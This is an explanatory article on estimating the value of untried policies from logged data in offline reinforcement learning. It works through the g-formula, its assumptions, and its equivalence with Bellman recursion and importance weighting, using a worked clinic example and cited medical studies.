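# Estimating the Value of Untried Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning: The g-Formula, and Monte Carlo Estimates from a Near-Optimal Logging Policy

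## Valuing a policy that was never run

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program receives a description of a situation, picks an action, gets a numerical reward, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on that action. Over many rounds it shifts towards the choices that earn more total reward. Normally it learns by trying actions and seeing what follows. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to find a good way of deciding using only a fixed file of decisions that somebody else made and what followed them.

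People accept this handicap because trying out a policy is often unacceptable. A program learning Go can lose a million games against itself without harming anyone, but Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider it out of the question to let a half-trained program treat patients. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add that an accurate simulator is hard to come by when patients, users or students are part of the system. Organisations do, however, have logs of their normal operations.

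Estimating how good a new decision rule would be is harder than scoring an ordinary prediction program. You can score a program that spots cats in photographs by running it on photographs it has not seen and counting the errors, because each photograph has a correct label whatever the program guesses. A log of decisions records only what happened after the action somebody took, not what would have happened after the others. Yet a program needs an estimate for each rule to choose the best one, and a hospital will want an estimate before it uses the chosen rule on patients. This task is called off-policy evaluation. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the fundamental problems of the field.

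Septic shock is a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients to derive a rule for when to add a second drug, vasopressin, to the standard one. They then estimated the rule's value on the records of other patients, 10,217 of them from outside the original hospitals. Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of those patients, while the rule would have started it in 87%, so more than half of them never got a drug that the rule called for. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when the clinicians' actions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81).

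Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, think this benefit is larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. At the death rates in these hospitals, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.87, the lower limit of that interval. The rule could still be correct, because it concerns timing, which may matter a good deal. But Murray and colleagues think such estimates justify a prospective test and cannot replace one, which seems right.

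### A clinic with two decisions

A small example introduces the standard vocabulary. All patients arrive at a clinic in the same condition, and at the first visit a doctor either treats each patient or does not. By the second visit, 40% of the treated patients and 60% of the untreated patients have fallen ill. The doctor sees who is ill and again decides whether to treat each patient. Each patient then either recovers from the original complaint or does not. A well patient recovers with probability 0.9 if untreated at the second visit and 0.8 if treated, while an ill patient recovers with probability 0.3 if untreated and 0.6 if treated. The first treatment affects recovery only by making illness less likely.

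At each decision the log contains a *state*, meaning whatever it records about the situation at that moment, an *action*, and a *reward*, a number that scores what came of it. Here the state at the second visit is "well" or "ill", and the only reward comes at the end, 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. One patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, $H$, which is two in the clinic. The sum of the rewards is the *return*:

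$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_H .$$

Many texts use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but this is unnecessary with two visits. A patient's return is therefore 1 or 0, and an average return is a recovery rate.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. It may be deterministic, such as "treat everyone at the first visit and only the ill at the second", or stochastic. The *logging policy*, also called the behaviour policy, is the one used to choose the actions in the records. At the clinic, the doctors' logging policy is to treat new patients with probability 0.9 and, at the second visit, to treat the ill with probability 0.9 and the well with probability 0.1. The *candidate policy*, also called the target or evaluation policy, is the one whose value we want to estimate. Two candidates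 are "treat at both visits" and "treat at the first visit and never at the second".

The *value* of a policy is its expected return,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G],$$

and the subscript carries the whole difficulty. The average runs over the trajectories that would arise if $\pi$ made the choices, while the log holds trajectories that arose when the doctors made them. The *Q-value* is the same idea from a point partway through:

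$$Q^{\pi}_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t + \dots + R_H \mid S_t = s, A_t = a].$$

The Q-value is the expected return from decision $t$ onwards if the action there is $a$, even if $\pi$ would select a different one, and later actions follow $\pi$. The clinic's second visit is the last, so the Q-value of treating an ill patient there is 0.6. At the first visit, the Q-value of treating depends on which actions the policy selects for well and ill patients at the second.

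Statisticians describe this using *potential outcomes*, the results one patient would have had under each possible course of action, taken or not. Each patient in the clinic has four potential returns, $G(1,1)$, $G(1,0)$, $G(0,1)$ and $G(0,0)$, where 1 stands for treatment and 0 for none, and only one of which is recorded in the log. The value of a candidate is the mean of its potential return over all patients. With one decision, we can reason about these quantities directly, as Sontag (2019) shows in *Causal Inference and Predicting Counterfactuals II* with a septic patient who may or may not go on a ventilator. The number of potential outcomes grows exponentially as we add later decisions, such as those about sedation and blood-pressure drugs. A hundred yes-or-no decisions give $2^{100}$ fixed plans, far more than any study has patients, which is one sign that long horizons make the problem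 harder.

*Monte Carlo* means estimating an average from samples. In this subject it covers two procedures that are easy to confuse. One is *model simulation*, which is what epidemiologists usually mean by the term. The analyst uses the logs to fit a model of how patients' conditions change over time, generates artificial patients treated according to the candidate policy, and averages their outcomes. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reinforcement Learning (II)* approximate the weighted average in Robins's g-formula this way. *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* gives the usual reason for simulating, which is that the exact integrals are generally intractable.

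The other procedure, the *logged-return estimate*, averages the returns recorded in the log, with or without weights, and uses no artificial patients. Sontag illustrates it with three patients, summing each one's rewards and averaging the three totals. Without weights, this average estimates the value of the policy that produced the records. In the clinic it is 75.56%, the recovery rate under the doctors' own policy, regardless of the candidate policy.

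### What the plain comparison gets wrong

The obvious way to estimate a candidate policy's value is to average the returns of only those patients whose recorded actions agree with it. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether patients who had the first treatment should have a second. Ignoring chance variation, a log of 10,000 patients would look like this.

| First visit | State at second visit | Second visit | Patients | Recovered |
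|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Well | Treated | 540 | 432 |
| Treated | Well | Not treated | 4,860 | 4,374 |
| Treated | Ill | Treated | 3,240 | 1,944 |
| Treated | Ill | Not treated | 360 | 108 |
| Not treated | Well | Treated | 40 | 32 |
| Not treated | Well | Not treated | 360 | 324 |
| Not treated | Ill | Treated | 540 | 324 |
| Not treated | Ill | Not treated | 60 | 18 |

Of the 9,000 patients who had a first treatment, 3,780 had a second, and 2,376 (63%) of those recovered. The other 5,220 had no second treatment, and 4,482 (86%) of them recovered. Going by these figures, the second treatment lowers the recovery rate by 23 points, and the clinic should stop giving it.

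Ill patients gain 30 points from the second treatment and well patients lose 10, so neither group loses 23. The 23-point gap comes from the doctors' choice of whom to treat. Of the patients who got a second treatment, 86% were ill, against 7% of those who didn't, so the comparison is mostly between sick people and healthy ones. Illness here is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Adjusting for it properly reverses the ranking of the two candidates. More data would not reverse it, because a log of ten million patients would show the same gap, 63% against 86%, only more precisely.

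Sorting patients by illness works for the second decision but hides the effect of the first. At the second decision, 60% of ill patients recover with treatment and 30% without; among the well, 80% and 90% do. For the first decision, consider patients who were ill at the second visit and treated there. Of those who had also received the first treatment, 1,944 out of 3,240 recovered, and of those who had not, 324 out of 540 did, which is 60% in both cases. The recovery rates also match in the other three combinations of illness and second treatment, so the first treatment appears to do nothing. In fact it helps by cutting the chance of illness from 0.6 to 0.4, since ill patients recover less often. This is the only way it helps, and comparing patients with the same illness status removes it.

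Illness depends on the first treatment and affects the choice of the second, so an analyst who ignores illness misjudges the second treatment, and one who holds it fixed misjudges the first. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, call this *treatment-confounder feedback* and give a numerical example where its effects are worse than in the clinic.

The example is a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people with HIV in which the drug has no effect on anyone's final health score. A coin toss decides the first treatment. The second depends on the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells: people with a high count get the drug with probability 0.4, and people with a low count with probability 0.8. Those who had the drug both times average 54.7 on the health score and those who never had it average 68, a difference of −13.3. Comparing people with the same CD4 level shrinks the difference to −8 at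 each level, but the true effect is zero. Both comparisons are wrong even though the trial has perfect adherence, known randomisation and no missing data.

The −8 in the HIV example arises because an unmeasured trait, the severity of the immune damage, affects both the CD4 count and the final score. The drug raises CD4 counts, so someone whose count is low despite the drug tends to have worse damage than someone whose count is low without it. Within the low-count group, the drug takers were therefore sicker from the start, which makes the drug look harmful. Sorting by illness in the clinic only conceals a real effect, because the clinic has no such hidden trait. When there is one, sorting can make an effect appear where none exists. Regression on the CD4 count does not help because, as Hernán and Robins point out, it also sorts people by that count. Their numbers are invented, so they show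 that the bias can occur but not how large it usually is in real studies.

### Where the problem turns up

HIV care had this structure for years. According to *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, before treating everyone on diagnosis became policy in 2016, doctors started therapy only once a patient's CD4 count fell below a threshold, and successful therapy then raised the count. The same feedback happens faster in intensive care, where drugs that raise blood pressure change the reading that guides the next dose. That reading is also related to survival.

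Mobile health produces a different kind of log, because researchers can randomise repeatedly. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) is motivated by a ten-day trial that repeatedly randomised support for people trying to quit smoking. *PFN-TS* (2026) reuses the Drink Less trial to value new policies. In that trial, 349 people at risk of hazardous drinking were randomised daily for thirty days to no phone message (probability 0.4), a standard message (0.3) or a tailored one (0.3). The reward was whether the person opened the app within the hour. The draw ignored the person's state, which removes half of the feedback loop and makes a plain comparison of the three options on a given day fair. But nobody ran a policy that picks the message according to the person's state, so the value of such a policy still has to be estimated.

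Recommendation systems are at the other extreme. A site that shows people more of what they clicked on yesterday has the full feedback loop, because past recommendations affect clicks and clicks affect the next recommendations. The site collects its logs in the ordinary course of business.

Epidemiologists and reinforcement learning researchers worked on this problem separately. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) traces the epidemiological work to Robins's 1986 work on treatments that vary over time. Reinforcement learning researchers wanted to learn about one policy from data generated by another, and Jiang and Xie trace the field's basic reweighting method to a 2000 paper by Precup and co-authors. Statisticians start from potential outcomes and ask when the data can identify them, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly start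 by assuming a process in which the past affects the future only through the current state. Uehara and colleagues remark that researchers in each community are often unaware of the other's publications.

The two fields nevertheless have corresponding methods. Sontag matches the epidemiologists' g-computation with fitting a model of the state transitions, and their g-estimation with Q-learning, which reinforcement learning uses to find the best Q-values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), g-computation is the same calculation as reinforcement learning's backward induction, which works from the last decision to the first, if three assumptions hold (consistency, positivity and sequential ignorability).

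## The g-formula and the assumptions behind it

Epidemiologists arrived at this calculation by studying factory workers. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chemical shortens lives, and compare workers who had long exposure with workers who had little. Sick workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so the workers with the longest exposure are those who stayed healthy enough to keep working. The chemical then looks safer than it is. Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto (1994), in *The Evolving Concept of the Healthy Worker Survivor Effect*, describe this as a continuing selection process that generally weakens the apparent harm of an exposure. It is another case of treatment-confounder feedback, in which employment status is the confounder, as illness is in the clinical example.

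James Robins, a physician who taught himself much of his statistics, took up the problem in 1982. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, he had co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases, where he regularly had to say whether chemicals at work had "more probable than not" caused a death. His biostatistics classes did not cover that question. Most biostatisticians then held that only randomised trials could show causation, but it would be unethical to expose workers to a poison at random.

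Robins published his answer in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. He treated an observational study as if it were a randomised trial in which each worker had received a whole exposure protocol, but the record of those protocols had been erased. Mortality under each protocol can still be worked out from the remaining data. Robins applied the method to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that arsenic raised both overall and lung cancer mortality, which standard methods had failed to detect. The "g" in g-formula stands for generalised treatment regimes, which are policies that can respond to changes in a person's condition.

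### Three assumptions

The g-formula connects potential outcomes, most of which nobody observes, to frequencies in a log. The conditions for this involve $S_2(a_1)$, the state a patient would be in at the second visit after first action $a_1$, and, as before, $G(a_1,a_2)$, the return the patient would have after both actions.

*Consistency* means that a patient who actually received some actions has the outcomes she would have had under those actions. If $A_1=a_1$ then $S_2=S_2(a_1)$, and if also $A_2=a_2$ then $G=G(a_1,a_2)$. The analyst can therefore read one potential outcome per patient from the record. Consistency fails when one label covers several different treatments. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2014), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, used STAR*D, a large depression trial, to find out when patients should switch treatment and when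 they should add to their current one. "Switch" covers more than one replacement. If clinicians following the resulting rule chose replacements differently from the trial's clinicians, "switch" would mean something else and the recorded outcomes would no longer describe it.

Consistency also fails when one patient's treatment affects another patient's outcome. If the illness in the clinic were contagious, treating everybody would protect people in a way we cannot see in a log where 90% of patients were treated. Schulte and colleagues list the absence of such effects as a separate condition, the stable unit treatment value assumption.

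*Sequential ignorability* means that, given the recorded history, the logged action is independent of future potential outcomes. Patients who got an action can then stand in for patients with the same recorded history who did not. Randomisation guarantees this by design, even when the probability of each action depends on the patient's recorded condition. Robins pictured such a trial as a collection of smaller trials. In the clinic there would be five, one at the first visit and four at the second, one for each combination of first treatment and illness.

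STAR*D shows how easily the assumption can fail even in a randomised trial. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the trial randomised specific treatments only within each patient's stated preference, so the choice between switching treatments and adding one was observational. If patients who felt bad in ways the depression score doesn't measure were keener to switch, switching would look worse than it is.

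*Positivity* means that every action the candidate policy may take has a positive chance of being logged in the same situation. Without it, the formula includes an average over an empty group. In Robins's data, for example, workers who leave their jobs receive no further exposure, so the records contain no evidence about a policy of exposing everyone for thirty years whether or not they keep their jobs.

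In the clinic example, suppose the doctors had never left an ill patient untreated at the second visit. The value of "treat first and never again" would then depend on a recovery rate that nobody had observed. Well patients, who make up 60%, would contribute 0.54, and ill patients could contribute anything from 0 to 0.4, so the value could lie between 0.54 and 0.94. The value of "treat first, then only the ill" would be unaffected, because that policy never leaves an ill patient untreated. Whether positivity holds therefore depends on the candidate policy as well as on the logged data. Schulte and colleagues call the largest class of policies that a given data set can support the "feasible regimes". If the policy of interest falls outside this class, they say, the analyst has to reconsider the class or find other data.

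### The two-stage formula, line by line

Suppose a candidate policy $\pi$ gives every patient the first action $a_1$, then gives action $d(s)$ to a patient in state $s$. A patient's return under this policy would be $G^{\pi}=G(a_1, d(S_2(a_1)))$. We want $V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G^{\pi}]$, the average over all patients, including those who received other actions.

Sequential ignorability at the first visit lets us replace all patients by those who received $a_1$. Positivity guarantees that there are some:

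$$\mathbb{E}[G^{\pi}] = \mathbb{E}[G^{\pi}\mid A_1=a_1].$$

We then split these patients by their recorded state at the second visit. This is the ordinary arithmetic of averages and takes no causal assumption:

$$= \sum_s P(S_2=s\mid A_1=a_1)\;\mathbb{E}[G^{\pi}\mid A_1=a_1,\,S_2=s].$$

Within each state, sequential ignorability at the second visit lets us narrow the group again, to the patients who received the action that the policy prescribes there. Positivity guarantees that each of these smaller groups has somebody in it:

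$$= \sum_s P(S_2=s\mid A_1=a_1)\;\mathbb{E}[G^{\pi}\mid A_1=a_1,\,S_2=s,\,A_2=d(s)].$$

Everyone in such a group received $a_1$, reached state $s$ and then received $d(s)$, which is exactly what the policy would have given them. By consistency, their recorded return is the return they would have had under the policy:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_s P(S_2=s\mid A_1=a_1)\;\mathbb{E}[G\mid A_1=a_1,\,S_2=s,\,A_2=d(s)].$$

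This is the two-stage g-formula. An analyst can compute every term on the right-hand side from the log. The formula weights each state by $P(s \mid a_1)$, its probability after the first action, whereas the plain comparison weights each state by its frequency among patients who got both actions.

The derivation needs ignorability only for the final return. Schulte and colleagues assume a stronger version that also covers the intermediate states, and Robins gave an example, retold by Richardson and Rotnitzky, where the difference matters. Rubber workers who think their eyes are sensitive can choose a job without formaldehyde when they are hired, and eye sensitivity later leads some of them to quit. The link between early exposure and staying employed is therefore not causal, so $P(s\mid a_1)$ is not the employment rate that exposure would produce. But eye sensitivity has nothing to do with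 lung cancer, and in the example the formula still gives the correct survival rate under each exposure plan, although neither of its two factors has a causal meaning on its own.

### The clinic's policies

For "always treat", the formula weights the recovery rates of treated patients by the 60% who are well and the 40% who are ill after a first treatment:

$$0.6\times 0.8 + 0.4\times 0.6 = 0.72.$$

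The g-formula gives $0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.3=0.66$ for "treat first and never again". The plain comparison, 63% against 86%, ranked these two policies in the wrong order. With two actions at each visit and two states at the second, there are eight deterministic policies, and the log supports all of them.

| First visit | Whom to treat at second visit | g-formula | Plain average of matching patients |
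|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | Everyone | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Treat | No one | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Treat | Only the ill | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Treat | Only the well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Don't treat | Everyone | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Don't treat | No one | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Don't treat | Only the ill | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Don't treat | Only the well | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best policy, with a value of 0.78, is to treat at the first visit and then treat only the ill. Ranking the policies by their plain averages puts treating nobody second, although it is the second-worst of the eight.

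The plain averages are correct in four rows because the doctors' chance of following those policies at the second visit did not depend on whether the patient was well or ill. In both states, they followed "only the ill" with probability 0.9 and "only the well" with probability 0.1, so the patients whose treatment matched either rule include well and ill people in the right proportions. The error appears when the chance of matching a policy depends on how the patient is doing.

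Policies that randomise need one more factor. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the general result, also due to Robins: if the assumptions hold for every deterministic policy that the random one could turn into, the analyst can weight each action by its probability under the policy. For the doctors' own policy, the recovery rate at the second visit is $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.9=0.89$ for the well and $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.3=0.57$ for the ill. After a first treatment this gives $0.6\times0.89+0.4\times0.57=0.762$, and without one it gives $0.4\times0.89+0.6\times0.57=0.698$. The doctors treat 90% of patients at the first visit, so the value is

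$$0.9\times 0.762+0.1\times 0.698=0.7556,$$

which is the average return in the log, as it should be. The doctors come within 0.025 of the best policy and beat the other seven deterministic ones.

### More than two decisions

For $H$ decisions, let $h_t$ be everything recorded before the action at decision $t$: all the states so far, including any rewards already received, and all the earlier actions. The proof repeats the same steps at each decision. Narrow the group by ignorability, split it by the next recorded state, and use consistency at the end. The result is

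$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H}\mathbb{E}[G\mid h_H,a_H]\;P(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{H}P(s_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

The g-formula sums over every possible trajectory, multiplying the average return of people with that trajectory by the probability that it would occur under $\pi$. That probability combines the chance of each new state given what came before, which the analyst takes from the log, with the chance of each action under $\pi$, which the analyst knows because they wrote the policy. Other writers later named the formula's distribution, which is the distribution of the logged data with the logging policy's factors removed. Richardson and Rotnitzky trace the name "manipulated density" to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines in 1993, and "truncated factorization" to Judea Pearl in 2000.

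With many decisions, the number of trajectories is huge and most never occur in the log, so analysts estimate the parts of the formula with fitted models. *PROTECT-Preterm*, the protocol of a study that will use the g-formula to compare probiotic strategies for very preterm infants, therefore includes correct regression models among its five assumptions, along with the three above and no interference between infants. The regression assumption concerns estimation from finite data, since the formula would hold without any model if the log were infinite.

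### The same number by Bellman's recursion

Reinforcement learning textbooks value a fixed policy by starting at the last decision and working back, a procedure that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. To keep the notation light, suppose as in the clinic that the only reward comes at the end. The recursion begins with the average return for each full history and last action:

$$Q^{\pi}_H(h_H,a_H)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid h_H,a_H].$$

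At each decision, the value of a history is the average Q-value over the actions that the policy might take, and the Q-value one decision earlier is the average of those values over the states that might come next:

$$V^{\pi}_t(h_t)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h_t)\,Q^{\pi}_t(h_t,a),\qquad Q^{\pi}_{t}(h_{t},a_{t})=\sum_{s}P(S_{t+1}=s\mid h_{t},a_{t})\,V^{\pi}_{t+1}(h_{t},a_{t},s).$$

Showing that the recursion equals the g-formula takes only school algebra. In the long sum above, the last action $a_H$ appears in just two factors, $\pi(a_H\mid h_H)$ and the average return, so we can factor out everything else and sum over $a_H$ first, which gives $V^{\pi}_H(h_H)$. The last state $s_H$ now appears only in its own probability and in $V^{\pi}_H$, so summing over it gives $Q^{\pi}_{H-1}$. Repeating these steps for the earlier actions and states leaves the average of $V^{\pi}_1$ over first states, which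 is $V(\pi)$. The recursion therefore computes the g-formula's sum over all trajectories by taking out common factors as it goes. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* gives both forms for a trial with three treatment times, one as a single integral and the other as nested conditional expectations.

In the clinic, "always treat" has a value of 0.8 for patients who are well at the second visit and 0.6 for those who are ill. Since 60% are well and 40% are ill, the average value is again 0.72.

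The same recursion finds the best policy if the analyst uses the largest Q-value at each step instead of the policy's average. At the second visit, it selects no treatment for well patients (Q-value 0.9) and treatment for ill patients (0.6). At the first visit, the Q-value is then 0.78 for treating and 0.72 for not treating, so it selects treatment. Searching over every policy requires a stronger positivity assumption than valuing one policy, because every action must have a positive probability in every history that occurs.

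*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits the result for optimal policies to a 2003 paper by Murphy and the translation between the two vocabularies to Schulte and colleagues, then proves the equivalence. The proof builds a decision process whose state is the full recorded history and whose only reward is the final outcome. Under the three assumptions, a policy's Bellman value in this process equals both its g-formula and its mean potential outcome. The survey also checks the identity on a small simulated problem with 56 histories, where three separate computations of the best value all give 3.5820. For 200 randomly drawn policies, the value in the decision process and the g-formula differ by less than $10^{-15}$.

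The equivalence is exact because the state in the theorem is the whole history. Most reinforcement learning programs instead use a short summary of the past, which requires a further assumption. Robins did not know of Bellman's work and reinvented dynamic programming in a 1989 paper. He remarked there that estimation was so hard that the method would be of only theoretical interest for finding the best policy from epidemiological data.

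### The same number by weighting

An analyst can also reach $V(\pi)$ without estimating how states follow one another. Write $\mu(a\mid h)$ for the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ after history $h$, and give each trajectory the weight

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(A_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(A_t\mid h_t)}.$$

The average of $W\times G$ over the log is a sum over trajectories, just like the g-formula, except that the probability of each trajectory contains $\mu$ where the g-formula has $\pi$. Multiplying by $W$ cancels every $\mu$ and puts a $\pi$ in its place, so

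$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[W\,G]=V(\pi).$$

Positivity appears here as the condition that the analyst never has to divide by zero.

In the clinic, 540 well patients and 3,240 ill patients were treated at both visits, as "always treat" requires. The doctors had a probability of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ of treating a well patient at both visits, so each of the 540 counts as $1/0.09\approx11.1$ people. For an ill patient the probability was $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, so each of the 3,240 counts as $1/0.81\approx1.23$ people. The weighted group has 6,000 well and 4,000 ill members, the same mix we would expect if all 10,000 patients were treated at the first visit. Of this weighted group, 7,200 recover.

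Richardson and Rotnitzky call this reweighted group a pseudo-population in which treatment no longer depends on illness. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) uses the same kind of weights to fit models of how the mean outcome varies across treatment plans.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) simulates a two-stage treatment programme whose aim is abstinence, with one recorded trait before each decision. The candidate policy gives everyone behavioural therapy first, then a combination of therapy and medication. Weighting the logged outcomes and applying dynamic programming to the same log both give a value of 0.6757, which matches the value computed from the simulator's own equations. The plain average over patients who received that sequence, calculated from the printed joint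 distribution, is higher, at about 0.81, because patients with the worse prognosis rarely started on behavioural therapy (about 5% did, against half of the others) and so are scarce among the patients who match the policy.

Agreement between weighting and dynamic programming does not test the causal assumptions, because the algebra that links the two methods uses only positivity. Bareinboim and colleagues run both on a one-decision example in which a hidden cause affects the action and the reward. Both methods return 0, but the true value is 0.4.

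### Which assumptions the data can test

Positivity is the easiest assumption to check, because the analyst can count the patients who received each action in each situation. The smallest group in the clinic's log has 40 patients, so every action occurred in every situation. Counting becomes less informative as histories get longer, because almost every patient's history is then unique. An empty cell may mean that the logging policy never takes that action after that history, or that the log doesn't yet include anyone with that history. If a computer chose the actions with known probabilities, the analyst can check those probabilities directly.

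In an observational study, the logged data cannot verify sequential ignorability, as Schulte and colleagues say, and more data do not help. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of two simulated environments whose logs have the same transition frequencies and the same average reward for every state and action. In one environment, the better action in each state is worth 8.2 in long-run reward and the worse one 7.56. In the other, the actions affect neither the next state nor the reward. An analyst with an unlimited log from one of them could not tell which it was. Both logs also satisfy the Markov property that reinforcement learning usually assumes, so testing for it would not distinguish them either. Knowledge of how the actions were chosen, or an experiment, can settle the question.

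Consistency depends on what an action label means and on whether patients affect each other. The logged outcomes give little evidence about either, because they never include the same patient under two courses of action. But someone who knows the clinic can often judge consistency quite well.

Once an analyst accepts the assumptions, data can test some causal claims, such as the claim that the choice of policy has no effect on the outcome. Robins showed that, given ignorability, this claim is true exactly when the first action is unrelated to the outcome in the log and the second action is unrelated to it among patients with the same first action and state. Neither condition holds in the clinic's log. Recovery is 76.2% after a first treatment and 69.8% without one, and among patients who are ill at the second visit, it is 60% with treatment and 30% without. An analyst who doubts ignorability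 can accept these frequencies and still reject the conclusion that the choice of policy affects the outcome.

### What would have happened to one patient

A policy's value is an average over a population. A different question is whether one particular ill patient, who recovered after the doctor treated her at the second visit, would have recovered without the treatment.

Among ill patients like her, 60% recover with treatment and 30% without. The share of recovered treated patients who would have recovered anyway depends on how the two potential outcomes are related. It is half if everyone who would recover without treatment would also recover with it, and 30% if the two outcomes are independent. It is zero if treatment cures only people who would otherwise have stayed sick and prevents recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it. All three cases produce the same log, the same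 eight policy values and the same results in any randomised trial. The g-formula gives 0.78 for the best policy in each case, so it can't be used to determine which is true.

To answer the question about one patient, an analyst needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each outcome as a fixed function of the state, the action and a noise term specific to that person. The analyst infers the noise from what happened, changes the action and recomputes the outcome. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use such models to pick out recorded episodes in which a learned policy would probably have led to a very different result, so that experts can review them. They demonstrate this on simulated sepsis patients.

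Several structural models can give the same effect for every action but different answers about individuals, so Oberst and Sontag have to choose among them. They assume that noise produces outcomes through the Gumbel-max mechanism, which satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability. With only two possible outcomes, the corresponding assumption is monotonicity, meaning that treatment never harms anyone, and in the clinic it gives the answer "half". This seems a reasonable way to find cases worth a second look, but a claim about a given patient is only as good as the assumed mechanism, which no trial could confirm.

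Robins faced this kind of individual question in compensation hearings, where he was asked about the death of one worker. In 1989 he and Sander Greenland proved that epidemiological data, even without confounding, can only put bounds on the probability that an exposure caused a particular death. If an ill patient in the clinic was treated and recovered, the probability that the treatment caused the recovery is between 0.5 and 1.

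## Computing the g-formula by simulation and by regression

In the clinic, an analyst can compute every term of the g-formula by counting patients. In larger logs, the terms come from fitted models, and the analyst can combine the models' predictions either forwards from the first decision or backwards from the last.

### Simulating forwards

Model simulation needs a fitted model for everything that the candidate policy does not control. The steps are:

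1. Fit a model of each next state given the recorded history and action, and a model of the return given the full history and the last action.
2. Draw a starting state for an artificial patient from the starting states in the log.
3. Let the candidate policy choose the action, draw the next state from the fitted model, and continue until the last decision.
4. Predict the artificial patient's return from the outcome model.
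5. Repeat for many artificial patients and average.

For "always treat" in the clinic, the fitted models give a 40% chance of illness after a first treatment. With a second treatment, the recovery rate is 0.8 for patients who are well and 0.6 for those who are ill. Out of 10,000 simulated patients, about 6,000 are well at the second visit and 4,000 are ill. The policy treats them all, and about 4,800 of the well patients and 2,400 of the ill patients recover, so the average recovery rate is about 0.72.

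The first large application of this method was *Intervening on Risk Factors for Coronary Heart Disease* (2009), by Taubman, Robins and colleagues. They used the Nurses' Health Study, in which the risk of coronary heart disease over twenty years was 3.50%. When they simulated the same women without smoking, and with more exercise, a better diet, moderate drinking and a lower body-mass index, the estimated risk fell to 1.89% (interval 1.46% to 2.41%). The consistency assumption is harder to defend for body-mass index, since people can lose weight by dieting, exercising or falling ill.

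Later studies use much the same method. *Hypothetical blood-pressure-lowering interventions and risk of stroke and dementia* simulates 10,000 people, samples their baseline characteristics with replacement from the real participants, and sets their blood pressure according to each strategy.

### Simulation error, sampling error and model error

Simulation error comes from using a finite number of artificial patients. If the analyst draws a recovery or non-recovery for each of 10,000 artificial patients, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.72\times0.28/10{,}000}\approx0.0045$. Using a million reduces it to 0.00045. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of drawing outcomes also reduces the error, to about 0.001 with 10,000 artificial patients.

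Sampling error comes from the finite number of real patients. Only 540 patients in the clinic's log were well at the second visit and got treatment both times, and their recovery rate gets 60% of the weight in the estimate. The estimate of 0.72 therefore has a standard error of about 0.011, however many artificial patients the analyst draws. Analysts usually measure this error with the bootstrap. They resample the real patients with replacement, refit every model, and rerun the whole simulation, and they repeat this process a few hundred times.

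Dong, Pullenayegum and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Irregularly Observed Data*, use a Bayesian method to estimate the best injection cycles of interleukin-7 for people with HIV. They draw many plausible sets of model parameters given the data and run the forward simulation for each set. Differences between the sets reflect sampling error, and the number of simulated patients per set controls simulation error.

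Model error remains even with unlimited real and artificial patients. Suppose the analyst assumes that the second treatment changes the chance of recovery by the same amount for everyone, when it actually lowers that chance by 10 percentage points for well patients and raises it by 30 for ill patients. Fitted by least squares to the 9,000 patients who had a first treatment, the model estimates a gain of 6 points for both groups.

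| Whom to treat at second visit | True value | Value under the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.72 | 0.797 |
| No one | 0.66 | 0.737 |
| Only the ill | 0.78 | 0.761 |
| Only the well | 0.60 | 0.773 |

The best policy now ranks third, and the worst ranks second.

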